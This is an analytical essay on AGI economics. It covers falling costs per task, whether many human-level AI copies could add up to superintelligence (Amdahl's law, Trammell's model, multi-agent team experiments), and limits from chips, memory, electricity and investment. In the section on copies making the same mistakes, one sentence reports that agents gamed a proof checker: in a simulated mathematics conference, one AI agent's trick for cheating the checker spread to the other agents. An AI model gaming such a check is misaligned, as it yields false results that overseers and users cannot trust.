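*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the problems, chose ones that he considered both difficult and important, and all were still open in August 2026. A model must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, so a program can check it. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours.

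Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and different arrangements of agents. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

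With eleven times the spending, Astra solved two and a half times as many problems. The official run cost about $10,000 per solution, and the three extra solutions required an average of about $67,000 each in additional spending. The successful attempts on those three problems cost only $363 to $1,384 each. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. A buyer who knew in advance which problems Astra could solve would have paid far less.

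Luck also affected the results, since Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried but needed three attempts to solve each of two others once. Epoch AI did not vary the budget systematically, so these results don't reliably show how the number of solutions changes with spending. The budget also has to cover translation into Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code.

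Even $67,000 is perhaps a year's pay for a junior mathematician, and Bloom picked problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A very high cost per task can therefore still be competitive when experts have failed at the task.

By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from proofs that OpenAI published that month, and its model had not been available for the August tests. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more computing, because AI companies disclose little about how much computing such results take. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run gives some idea of the scale. It used 130 billion tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at $50 per million, the highest output price in *Same Context, Different Agents*. OpenAI presumably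 paid less than a customer would.

### An AGI that costs more than an expert

Suppose the first AGI matches a human expert who costs $100 an hour, but needs $10,000 of computing to do an hour's worth of work. If the AGI's cost starts at K times the expert's and falls by a factor of r each year, the two costs are equal after log K / log r years. Here K is 100, so if the AGI's cost falls thirteenfold each year, it equals the expert's after 1.8 years.

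| Yearly fall in the cost of the same work | Starts at 10 times the expert | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 11 months | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 5-fold (low end for Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold (better algorithms alone) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu, per token) | 4.5 years | 9 years | 13.5 years |
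| 1.4-fold (cheaper hardware alone) | 6.5 years | 13 years | 19 years |

At most of these rates, AGI would stop being expensive well within ten years. The 1.7-fold rate is probably too slow for whole tasks, because newer models can often do the same work with fewer tokens, and the 13-fold rate is probably too fast for an expert's job, because it comes from tests on which developers compete. If AGI starts at 100 times the expert's cost, the expensive period seems more likely to last about two to five years than ten.

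The starting multiple depends on when AGI arrives and how developers build it. If the cost of the best results tripled each year for three years before AGI, the first version would start 27 times as expensive, which adds about 1.3 years to the wait in the 13-fold row and two years in the 5-fold row. But costs at the frontier are rising partly because models are taking on longer jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that the relevant comparison is with the cost of a person doing the same task. Ord suspects that the cost of AI agents has grown even faster than the length of the tasks they can do, but in Tremlett and Ord he calls his evidence weak and noisy.

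Several things could lengthen the wait. Epoch AI notes that models below a certain size may never have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them, and that heavily distilled models already seem more brittle. Brittleness matters more in a month of legal work, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result, than in a set of multiple-choice questions. A chip shortage would also raise the rent on each chip, offsetting some of the savings from better software.

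Scores can also overstate what a buyer gets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. The price of a fixed ability can start to fall only once some system has that ability, and for much expert work no system had it by late 2026.

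The decline also depends on new models. Zhu found that the list price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. If a government banned the training of new models just after the first AGI appeared, cheaper models with the same ability might never reach the market either. If its price fell by 7% a year, an AGI that cost ten times as much as an expert would take more than thirty years to match the expert's price, although competition among sellers and cheaper chips might shorten that.

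## Would many human-level copies add up to something superhuman?

Suppose AGI becomes cheap enough for one company to run a million copies, but no copy is ever better than a competent person. Genewein and colleagues think the copies together could still be an ASI. They write that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than before, it would be hard to argue that this was not the step from AGI to ASI. They respond the same way to Lerchner's hypothesis of an abstraction barrier, that AI cannot form new concepts. Even if the barrier kept each system near the human level, a collective might far exceed that level.

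People who think many human-level copies would add up to something superhuman compare them to a human organisation. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a fully automated company staffed by AGIs might do the same.

### What copies can do that employees can't

An employer who wants twenty times as many researchers has to find and train them, which takes years. The owner of an AGI could start twenty times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. Each copy would start with everything the original knew, so it would need no onboarding. The owner could also pause all the copies and resume them later exactly where they left off, or save a backup before a risky experiment and restore it afterwards. It could train one copy as a specialist, run thousands of that specialist while there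 was demand, and then switch them off.

Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a limited number of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so a company of copies could have fewer layers. Copies could also coordinate without a boss by trading services at prices set by auction.

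One copy can become a million very quickly. However, it is hard to merge a million copies back into one after they have spent a week on different problems. They can pool the small adjustments that training makes to a model, or write reports. If each wrote a 1,000-token report, the chief executive would have a billion tokens to read, far more than current models can take in at once. Some copies would have to summarise the reports of others, which would bring back the layers of management.

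### Steps that must happen in order

Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 about computers with many processors, also applies to workers. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/N).

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 95 of those days are work that can be split among copies. A thousand copies would finish it in just over five days, about 20 times as fast. A million copies would hardly improve on that, because the other five days of work must be done in sequence. Running each copy ten times as fast would cut those five days to half a day, but only if the copies spend that time thinking rather than waiting for a physical process such as cell growth.

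*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to people working with AI agents. It treats work that is new to the agents and needs a person's thought as the part that can't be divided. An AGI could presumably do that part itself, which would remove one sequential step but not the others.

The same paper describes a counterpoint called Gustafson's law, under which extra workers can do more jobs in the same time even when they can't finish one job sooner. The million copies could run a million separate 100-day projects. An economic model by Epoch AI assumes this kind of growth, with twice as many copies producing twice as much. That is reasonable when each copy serves a different customer, but much less so when all the copies are looking for the same cure. Epoch AI counts the assumption among the model's unrealistic ones.

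Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. In 1975, Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, used this growth in pairs to explain why adding people to a late project tends to make it later. Copies can read much faster than people, but if each has to read what all the others write, the total reading still grows with the square of their number.

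### A hundred Einsteins

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 101 copies would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If they all got the same questions wrong, the vote would be right 70% of the time, no better than one copy.

Phil Trammell suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr as a pair. He thinks current copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and that this severely limits what they can do together. But he expects the problem to shrink, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains. Genewein and colleagues consider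 it an open question whether identical models with different instructions can gain much from working together. They note that groups of AIs today gain mostly from working in parallel, while human groups also gain from specialization.

Communication can make the problem worse. At the simulated mathematics conference that Paglieri and colleagues studied, one agent's trick for cheating the proof checker spread quickly to the others. A false result could spread through a company of copies in the same way.

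### Trammell's model

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has built these objections into a model of technological progress. He starts from a difference between making goods and finding ideas. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can repeat what it already does. But if it doubles its researchers and the new ones repeat the others' work, the second copy of each discovery is almost worthless.

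The standard economic models allow for some of this, since doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. But they still assume that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, and better robots might later let them rebuild the factory quickly. Until then, the factory can make use of only a limited number of engineers.

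Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". It includes anything that helps people or machines divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and combine the results, such as software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI researcher and could use up to 100,000. The number of copies grows tenfold each year, and the number it can use grows threefold. After three years it has a million copies and could use 2.7 million, so every copy still helps. After five years it has 100 million but can use only about 24 million. From the end of the fourth year on, useful effort grows only threefold a year, however many more copies the company runs.

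This matters for the intelligence explosion because the usual argument for one relies on growing numbers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. To judge whether this would explode, economists compare how fast algorithms have improved in the past with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the feedback seems strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell accepts this as a necessary condition but says the outcome also depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

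1. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, copies never outrun the company's ability to use them, and the conventional result stands.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology that the research is advancing, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

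Technology keeps advancing in all three cases, so none of them is a plateau. The model would produce a plateau only if parallelisation technology almost stopped improving while new ideas became harder to find. Trammell concludes that automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that the evidence for one, and especially for its timing, is incomplete.

He also expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over research, because copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. After that, improvement would depend on research into coordination, which has the same limits as any other research. AI researchers might also speed up progress by each developing better judgment about what to investigate. If individual ability had plateaued, they could no longer do this, and coordination would matter more.

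The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured parallelisation technology, the new quantity it introduces. Trammell's impression is that this technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small public language model, more efficiently. Every group would have the same amount of time, so that differences between groups reflected their size and not the growing difficulty of a long project. Experimenters could then see at what size agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

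### Small teams at equal budgets

Experiments that compare a team of AI agents with a single agent often give the team more computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of Anthropic's agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team of up to four agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To try to make the comparison fair, they gave the single agent proportionally more rounds of reasoning, to match the team's total. In the first kind of team, a manager directed the other agents. In the second, the agents talked among themselves, and the third combined both arrangements. In the fourth, the agents worked separately before a final step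 joined their answers.

| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team, relative to one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

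The average effect of using a team was −0.3%. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and a manager then combined their findings. A typical Minecraft task was to look up a recipe, move six blocks into place and craft a wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

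Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams tend to do worse on tasks that a single agent already completes more than about 45% of the time. With only six kinds of task, it's hard to separate this effect from that of how well each task divides. The best teams gained slightly on office tasks, which are above the threshold, while most teams did worse than a single agent on typed commands, which are below it. The researchers' full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. Still, it makes sense that a team has less to add when one agent usually succeeds.

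In the study's most quoted figure, agents working separately "amplified" errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a manager. This measures the extra work that coordination failures caused, but it is easy to misread as an increase in failed tasks. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

In other experiments, the best team size is often small. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of copies of one model improved as they grew and then got worse, while token use rose with the square of team size. On logic and abstract algebra, one model's accuracy fell by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in building websites, where adding agents at first saved tokens per agent and then wasted them. *Language Model Teams as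 Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams on tasks with different numbers of interdependent steps. Teams barely sped up the sequential tasks, and even on the most divisible ones their speedup fell well short of the limit set by Amdahl's law.

### Ten teams of ten

The closest experiment so far to Trammell's is in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 long tasks, including speeding up software for graphics chips, attacking a browser and writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. An automatic scorer could grade every attempt, and only the best one counted. The agents all ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

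The researchers compared 100 agents working alone, in ten teams of ten, and in one team of 100. Teammates could post and read notes on a shared forum. The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents by an average of 27% across 12 tasks, and did better on 10 of them. The researchers tried the single large team on only four tasks, and the small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. Increasing the large team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score on all four, even though this gave it more computing power.

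Basic statistics explains much of this. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million. The benefit of more attempts therefore grows very slowly. Teamwork can raise μ. On one task, a single agent averaged 52 points, the best of ten separate agents 69, and a team of ten 79. But one large team is a single attempt, so it gets no benefit from luck.

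The formula also suggests why a million copies may be worth less than a million people. People differ so much that the best of a million at some skill is extraordinary. Copies differ only in how each attempt happens to go, so σ is smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than Qwen, scored high, but its scores varied little between attempts, so running it more often added little. For the same money, Qwen teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks.

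On the task where the researchers tested this, giving one agent more time helped less than adding a second agent. One agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points. If the ability of individual agents plateaued, owners would have a similar reason to use their computing power to run small groups.

Better ways of sharing work between agents can considerably raise the amount of computing that is useful. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. When the agents worked in sequence, it was better to start a fresh attempt after about 22 calls to the model. When the system split the proof into smaller goals and shared progress between them, continuing remained better up to about 1,200 calls. In this example, better parallelisation raised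 the useful number of calls per attempt by a factor of more than 50, though on one kind of problem that divides unusually well.

Stronger models may also make larger teams worthwhile. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, where scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. The tests did not compare one big team with several small ones, so they don't show that one big team was the best use of the computing. Far more agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but human researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents around and passed ideas between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we don't know how much using so many helped.

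### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Many copies can divide up a search when someone can check the results. Thousands of them can each look for a proof or a security hole, and only one has to succeed. Copies can also divide work that consists of many separate cases, or of several topics that one report can bring together. Work is hard to divide when each step depends on the last or every part has to fit every other. Wilson Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the software company Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

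A separate problem is that some work has no reliable judge. A million copies could write a million plans for reforming a school system, but if no copy judges plans better than a competent person, the company may not pick the best one. The Wang and Chen experiments avoided this problem by using only tasks with automatic scorers.

If individual ability plateaued, collective ability would therefore still grow, but unevenly. Groups of copies would keep getting better at large searches and at handling many separate jobs. They would improve at sequential work mainly by running faster, and might improve little at work that is hard to judge. This weakens the claim that copies alone would add up to an ASI, which has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually every task.

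But human organisations have the same difficulties. The tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's definition of ASI also have to wait for each other, hold meetings and repeat each other's work. To outperform them, copies only have to lose less time to this than people do, and copies that think ten times as fast would have a large advantage even on sequential steps. An AGI should also be about as good as a typical person at organising work, so a company of copies could start by imitating how a human company runs. No published experiment has compared a large team of AIs with a human organisation of similar size.

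What a large collective of copies could do would depend heavily on the level at which individual ability stopped. If each copy matched a good specialist in every field, the collective would have a good chance of beating human organisations at most tasks. Copies at the level of the median person would find it much harder. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who chose their moves together by online vote, with strong young players advising them. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen played a similar game against about 143,000 people and drew. Both crowds played far better than their average member would have alone, but combining their votes was not enough to beat the champion.

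## Can chips, memory and electricity keep growing?

To run more copies of an AGI, its owners need more efficient software or more chips. Software can spread within hours, but a new chip has to be manufactured and installed in a data centre with enough electricity, and it has to earn enough to repay its buyer. A shortfall at any of these steps limits how many copies the owners can run.

### From silicon to a working data centre

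Factories called fabs print the circuits that do an AI chip's arithmetic onto thin silicon discs called logic wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced logic wafers. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the finished circuits to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM holds the model's weights and feeds them to the circuits quickly.

| What is needed | Main suppliers | Rough time to add a lot more |
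|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | 3 to 5 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 1 to 2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 to 5 years |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and their builders | 1 to 3 years |
| Grid connection | Local grid operators | Often several years |
| Money | Cloud companies' profits, lenders, shareholders | Months, if investors are willing |

The figure for wafers comes from C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC and says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output (SemiWiki, 2026). Times for buildings and grid connections vary more. In 2024 xAI took only about four months to fill a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines.

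Fabs take so long to build that money spent now buys chips several years later. TSMC invested $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives TSMC's 2026 budget as $60 to $64 billion. But TrendForce (2026) reports that Wei expected the 2026 spending to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027. In the meantime, TSMC is converting some older production lines to make newer circuits. NOWnews' *台積電法說會／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that TSMC's next large fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, should start production between 2027 and 2028.

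### The memory shortage

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, when four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the main bottleneck.

Epoch AI found that over all of 2025, the four designers bought more than 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic circuits. They can get more logic by outbidding companies that make phones and laptops, but they can't get much more HBM this way because they already buy almost all of it.

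Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory, since both use the same wafers. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that a Samsung executive thought HBM could rise from 20% of the industry's output in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. This leaves less memory for other uses, and Kiến Thức's *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã* (2026) reports that the contract price of one standard memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, memory makers earned nearly five times as much as a year earlier while selling only about 4% more memory.

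By most accounts, memory was still the scarcest component in late 2026. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed production capacity until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). The company has committed more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to long-term customers, and one new $13 billion plant will not open until 2030. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

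Memory makers have an interest in warning of a shortage, because customers who expect one sign longer contracts at higher prices. But buyers are acting as if they believe the warnings. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory deals (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

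The other components were also in short supply. In October TSMC said it still couldn't meet demand for packaging. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites an estimate that the shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during the year. If HBM became abundant, chip makers would probably soon run short of packaging or wafers.

Despite high prices, memory makers aren't building faster because they remember 2023, when prices collapsed and SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* describes a new fab as "a demand forecast made in concrete" because its owner has to believe that today's demand will outlast several generations of chips, and that more efficient models won't need less memory. This caution prolongs the shortage, but it also makes a glut less likely.

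### Data centres and electricity

Some buyers had ordered chips but had no data-centre space for them. In October, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity it planned to rent. In September, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years, more than seven times the capacity of Colossus 2.

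Plans like these are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Britain, requests for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and the energy regulator Ofgem attributes at least 80 gigawatts of the rise to data centres. But a place in the queue is valuable, so developers have an incentive to apply early and to request more power than they need. Ofgem has proposed fees and progress checks to remove projects that have no customer or financing. Local opposition can also stop projects that have customers and financing.

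The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would use just under 3% by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this. If each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 needs about a kilowatt, including cooling, AI chips use about 20 gigawatts, or 0.6% of the world's electricity.

That share could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and If Anyone Builds It puts the gain in energy efficiency at 40% a year. At those rates, electricity use would grow by a factor of 2.6/1.4, or nearly 1.9, each year. AI would need 10% of the world's present electricity supply in under five years and 30% in a little over six. Companies probably can't build power stations that fast, so the recent growth in hardware will almost certainly slow within ten years.

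### Ten more years of rising spending?

The four largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

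If that continued, they would be spending $12 trillion a year in a little over five years, a tenth of the present world economy. After seven years, they would be spending about as much as the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. After ten, they would be spending more than the size of today's world economy. Spending on AI can't grow like this for ten years unless the economy grows enormously too.

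Investors may stop the growth much earlier. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after their investments in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. That would be another rise of about 60%. Oracle expects its spending to peak by its 2028 financial year and fall in 2029.

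Smaller companies have less room to borrow. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that many AI labs and specialised cloud companies were growing faster than their balance sheets could support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

The spending figures also overstate the growth in computing. When memory prices rise fivefold, some of the extra money goes to memory makers' profits rather than to more chips.

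### If investment stopped growing

Computing would keep growing even if investment stopped growing. Suppose spending on chips grows 1.7-fold a year until 2026 and then stays at that level. Suppose also that chips last five years, and that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues use. Algorithms also become three times more efficient every year.

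| Years after spending levels off | Installed computing | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 times | 3 times | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 5.2 times | 27 times | 140 times |
| 5 | 12 times | 243 times | 2,900 times |
| 10 | 92 times | 59,000 times | 5.4 million times |

Installed computing nearly doubles in the first year because the companies bought few chips in earlier years and so have few to retire. After five years, it grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 50% a year.

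The 59,000-fold gain from algorithms is the least reliable number in the table. Researchers achieved threefold yearly gains while also getting more chips for experiments every year, and they might not sustain that pace if the supply of chips grew more slowly. Even without better algorithms, a 92-fold increase in computing would raise the 19 million copies in the earlier middle case to about 1.7 billion. If chips kept becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, the increase in computing would take only about four times as much electricity.

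The assumption about chip prices could fail, at least for a while. Memory, the largest part of an AI chip's component cost, became much more expensive in 2026. If that continued for a few years, a fixed budget could stop buying more computing each year, though high prices also give memory makers a reason to expand production.

### War and financial collapse

The worst supply shock would probably be a war over Taiwan or a blockade of it. TSMC is building fabs elsewhere, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that it would take a "very long time" for American plants to meet American customers' needs, according to Quartz (2026). Slow permits and a shortage of skilled builders were making a goal of producing at least 30% of the most advanced chips in the US unattainable.

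If no new chips arrived, the existing ones would keep working. In the example above, most of the world's AI computing is less than a year old because purchases have grown so fast. If chips last five years, installed computing would fall about 15% in three years and almost 40% in four, and would be gone after five, though owners would try to keep old chips running longer. Building replacement fabs elsewhere would take at least three to five years, and probably more if many of TSMC's engineers couldn't leave Taiwan.

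A war could stop the growth of AI hardware for most of a decade. The remaining chips might still run more copies of AI systems if software kept improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research mathematically and finds that a shortage of physical infrastructure can limit how much AI people can use without changing whether each improvement in AI leads to further ones.

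An investment crash would do less damage. If spending on chips fell to a quarter of its 2026 level and stayed there, while chips kept improving at the usual rate, installed computing would still almost double in three years and triple in five, because that is still a lot of money. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since chip makers with much less income might not improve their products as quickly.

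If Anyone Builds It argues that the pattern of "AI winters", in which public funders gave up on AI because it didn't produce results, has ended now that AI earns billions from customers. That is a good argument against one kind of crash, but investors can also lose money on technology that works if they pay or borrow too much, as they did with British railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cable around 2000. People kept using the railways and cables afterwards, and an AGI's owner might similarly be able to rent cheap chips after an AI crash.

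### How far away are the physical limits?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much effective compute could grow if money, politics and other human constraints didn't limit it. Forethought is the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work. The note measures this growth in factors of ten and divides it into three parts.

The first part is software. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> a second for thirty years. It assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup>, with training compute growing as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation is as useful in GPT-6 as in the brain, the brain learns with five factors of ten less computation. Better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's might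 add another four to ten factors of ten. The total is 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

The second part is chip technology, which Forethought measures in operations per joule of energy. It cites an estimate that present methods allow about 200 times more operations per joule, or two factors of ten. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, the limit is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at 10<sup>13</sup>, about six factors of ten below that limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might in principle exceed it.

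The third part is the number of chips. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow 300,000-fold growth, or about five factors of ten. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine factors of ten.

Software improvements alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips would bring the total to 18, and making more chips on Earth would bring it to 23. The authors call this a rough note, say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before these limits are reached.

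The software estimate looks the weakest. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took 200 times fewer operations than Forethought assumed for GPT-6. If an AGI needed no more than Grok 4 did, software could improve by about two fewer orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation range a hundredfold in either direction, which could add or remove two more. The estimate of four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain is mostly a judgment about how much better than evolution engineers could do.

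Even with errors of this size, computing would not reach the limits within ten years. The growth of 10<sup>10</sup> that Genewein and colleagues project for a decade would use up less than half of Forethought's 23 factors of ten. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, they would take almost 16 years to improve 200-fold, the most that present methods are thought to allow. Limited supplies of electricity and money would slow the growth of computing much earlier than physical limits would.

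### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts and can do about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> low-precision operations per joule. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it does 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule, about 18 times as many as the chip. But on Carlsmith's lowest estimate of the brain's operations per second, the H100 is already more than five times as efficient as the brain, and on his highest the brain is nearly 1,800 times as efficient as the H100, so we learn little from comparing them per operation.

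Comparing the power needed to do whole jobs is more useful. In the middle case for the number of copies, each copy of an AGI needs about half an H100-equivalent, or 500 watts, the same power as 25 brains. A copy needs 160 kilowatts in the low case, the same as 8,000 brains, and about 4 watts in the high case, less than one brain.

*If Anyone Builds It* points out that a whole person uses only about 100 watts, and concludes that nothing fundamental prevents a general intelligence from running on so little. This seems right, and it means energy can't impose a ceiling at the human level. It doesn't show that engineers could match the brain's efficiency within ten years. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a chip spends much of its energy moving data between its memory and processing circuits. Building something that works more like a brain might take decades.

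The comparison also leaves out the energy used in learning. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, and each person has to learn separately, whereas copies of an AI share one training run. Even if that run used 500 gigawatt-hours, which is a lot, the energy divided among 19 million copies would be only about 26 kilowatt-hours each.

The brain's efficiency also gives it little advantage in cost. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a copy that uses 500 watts costs about $440 a year, while renting its chip costs up to $27,000. The inefficiency of chips matters mainly when there are many copies. Eight billion copies at 500 watts each would need about 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's power stations now produce on average. At 20 watts each, they would need 160 gigawatts, less than 5% of that output. If chips became 40% more efficient every year, they would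 get from 500 watts to 20 in a little under ten years, even without better software.

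## Could AI researchers get round a shortage of computing?

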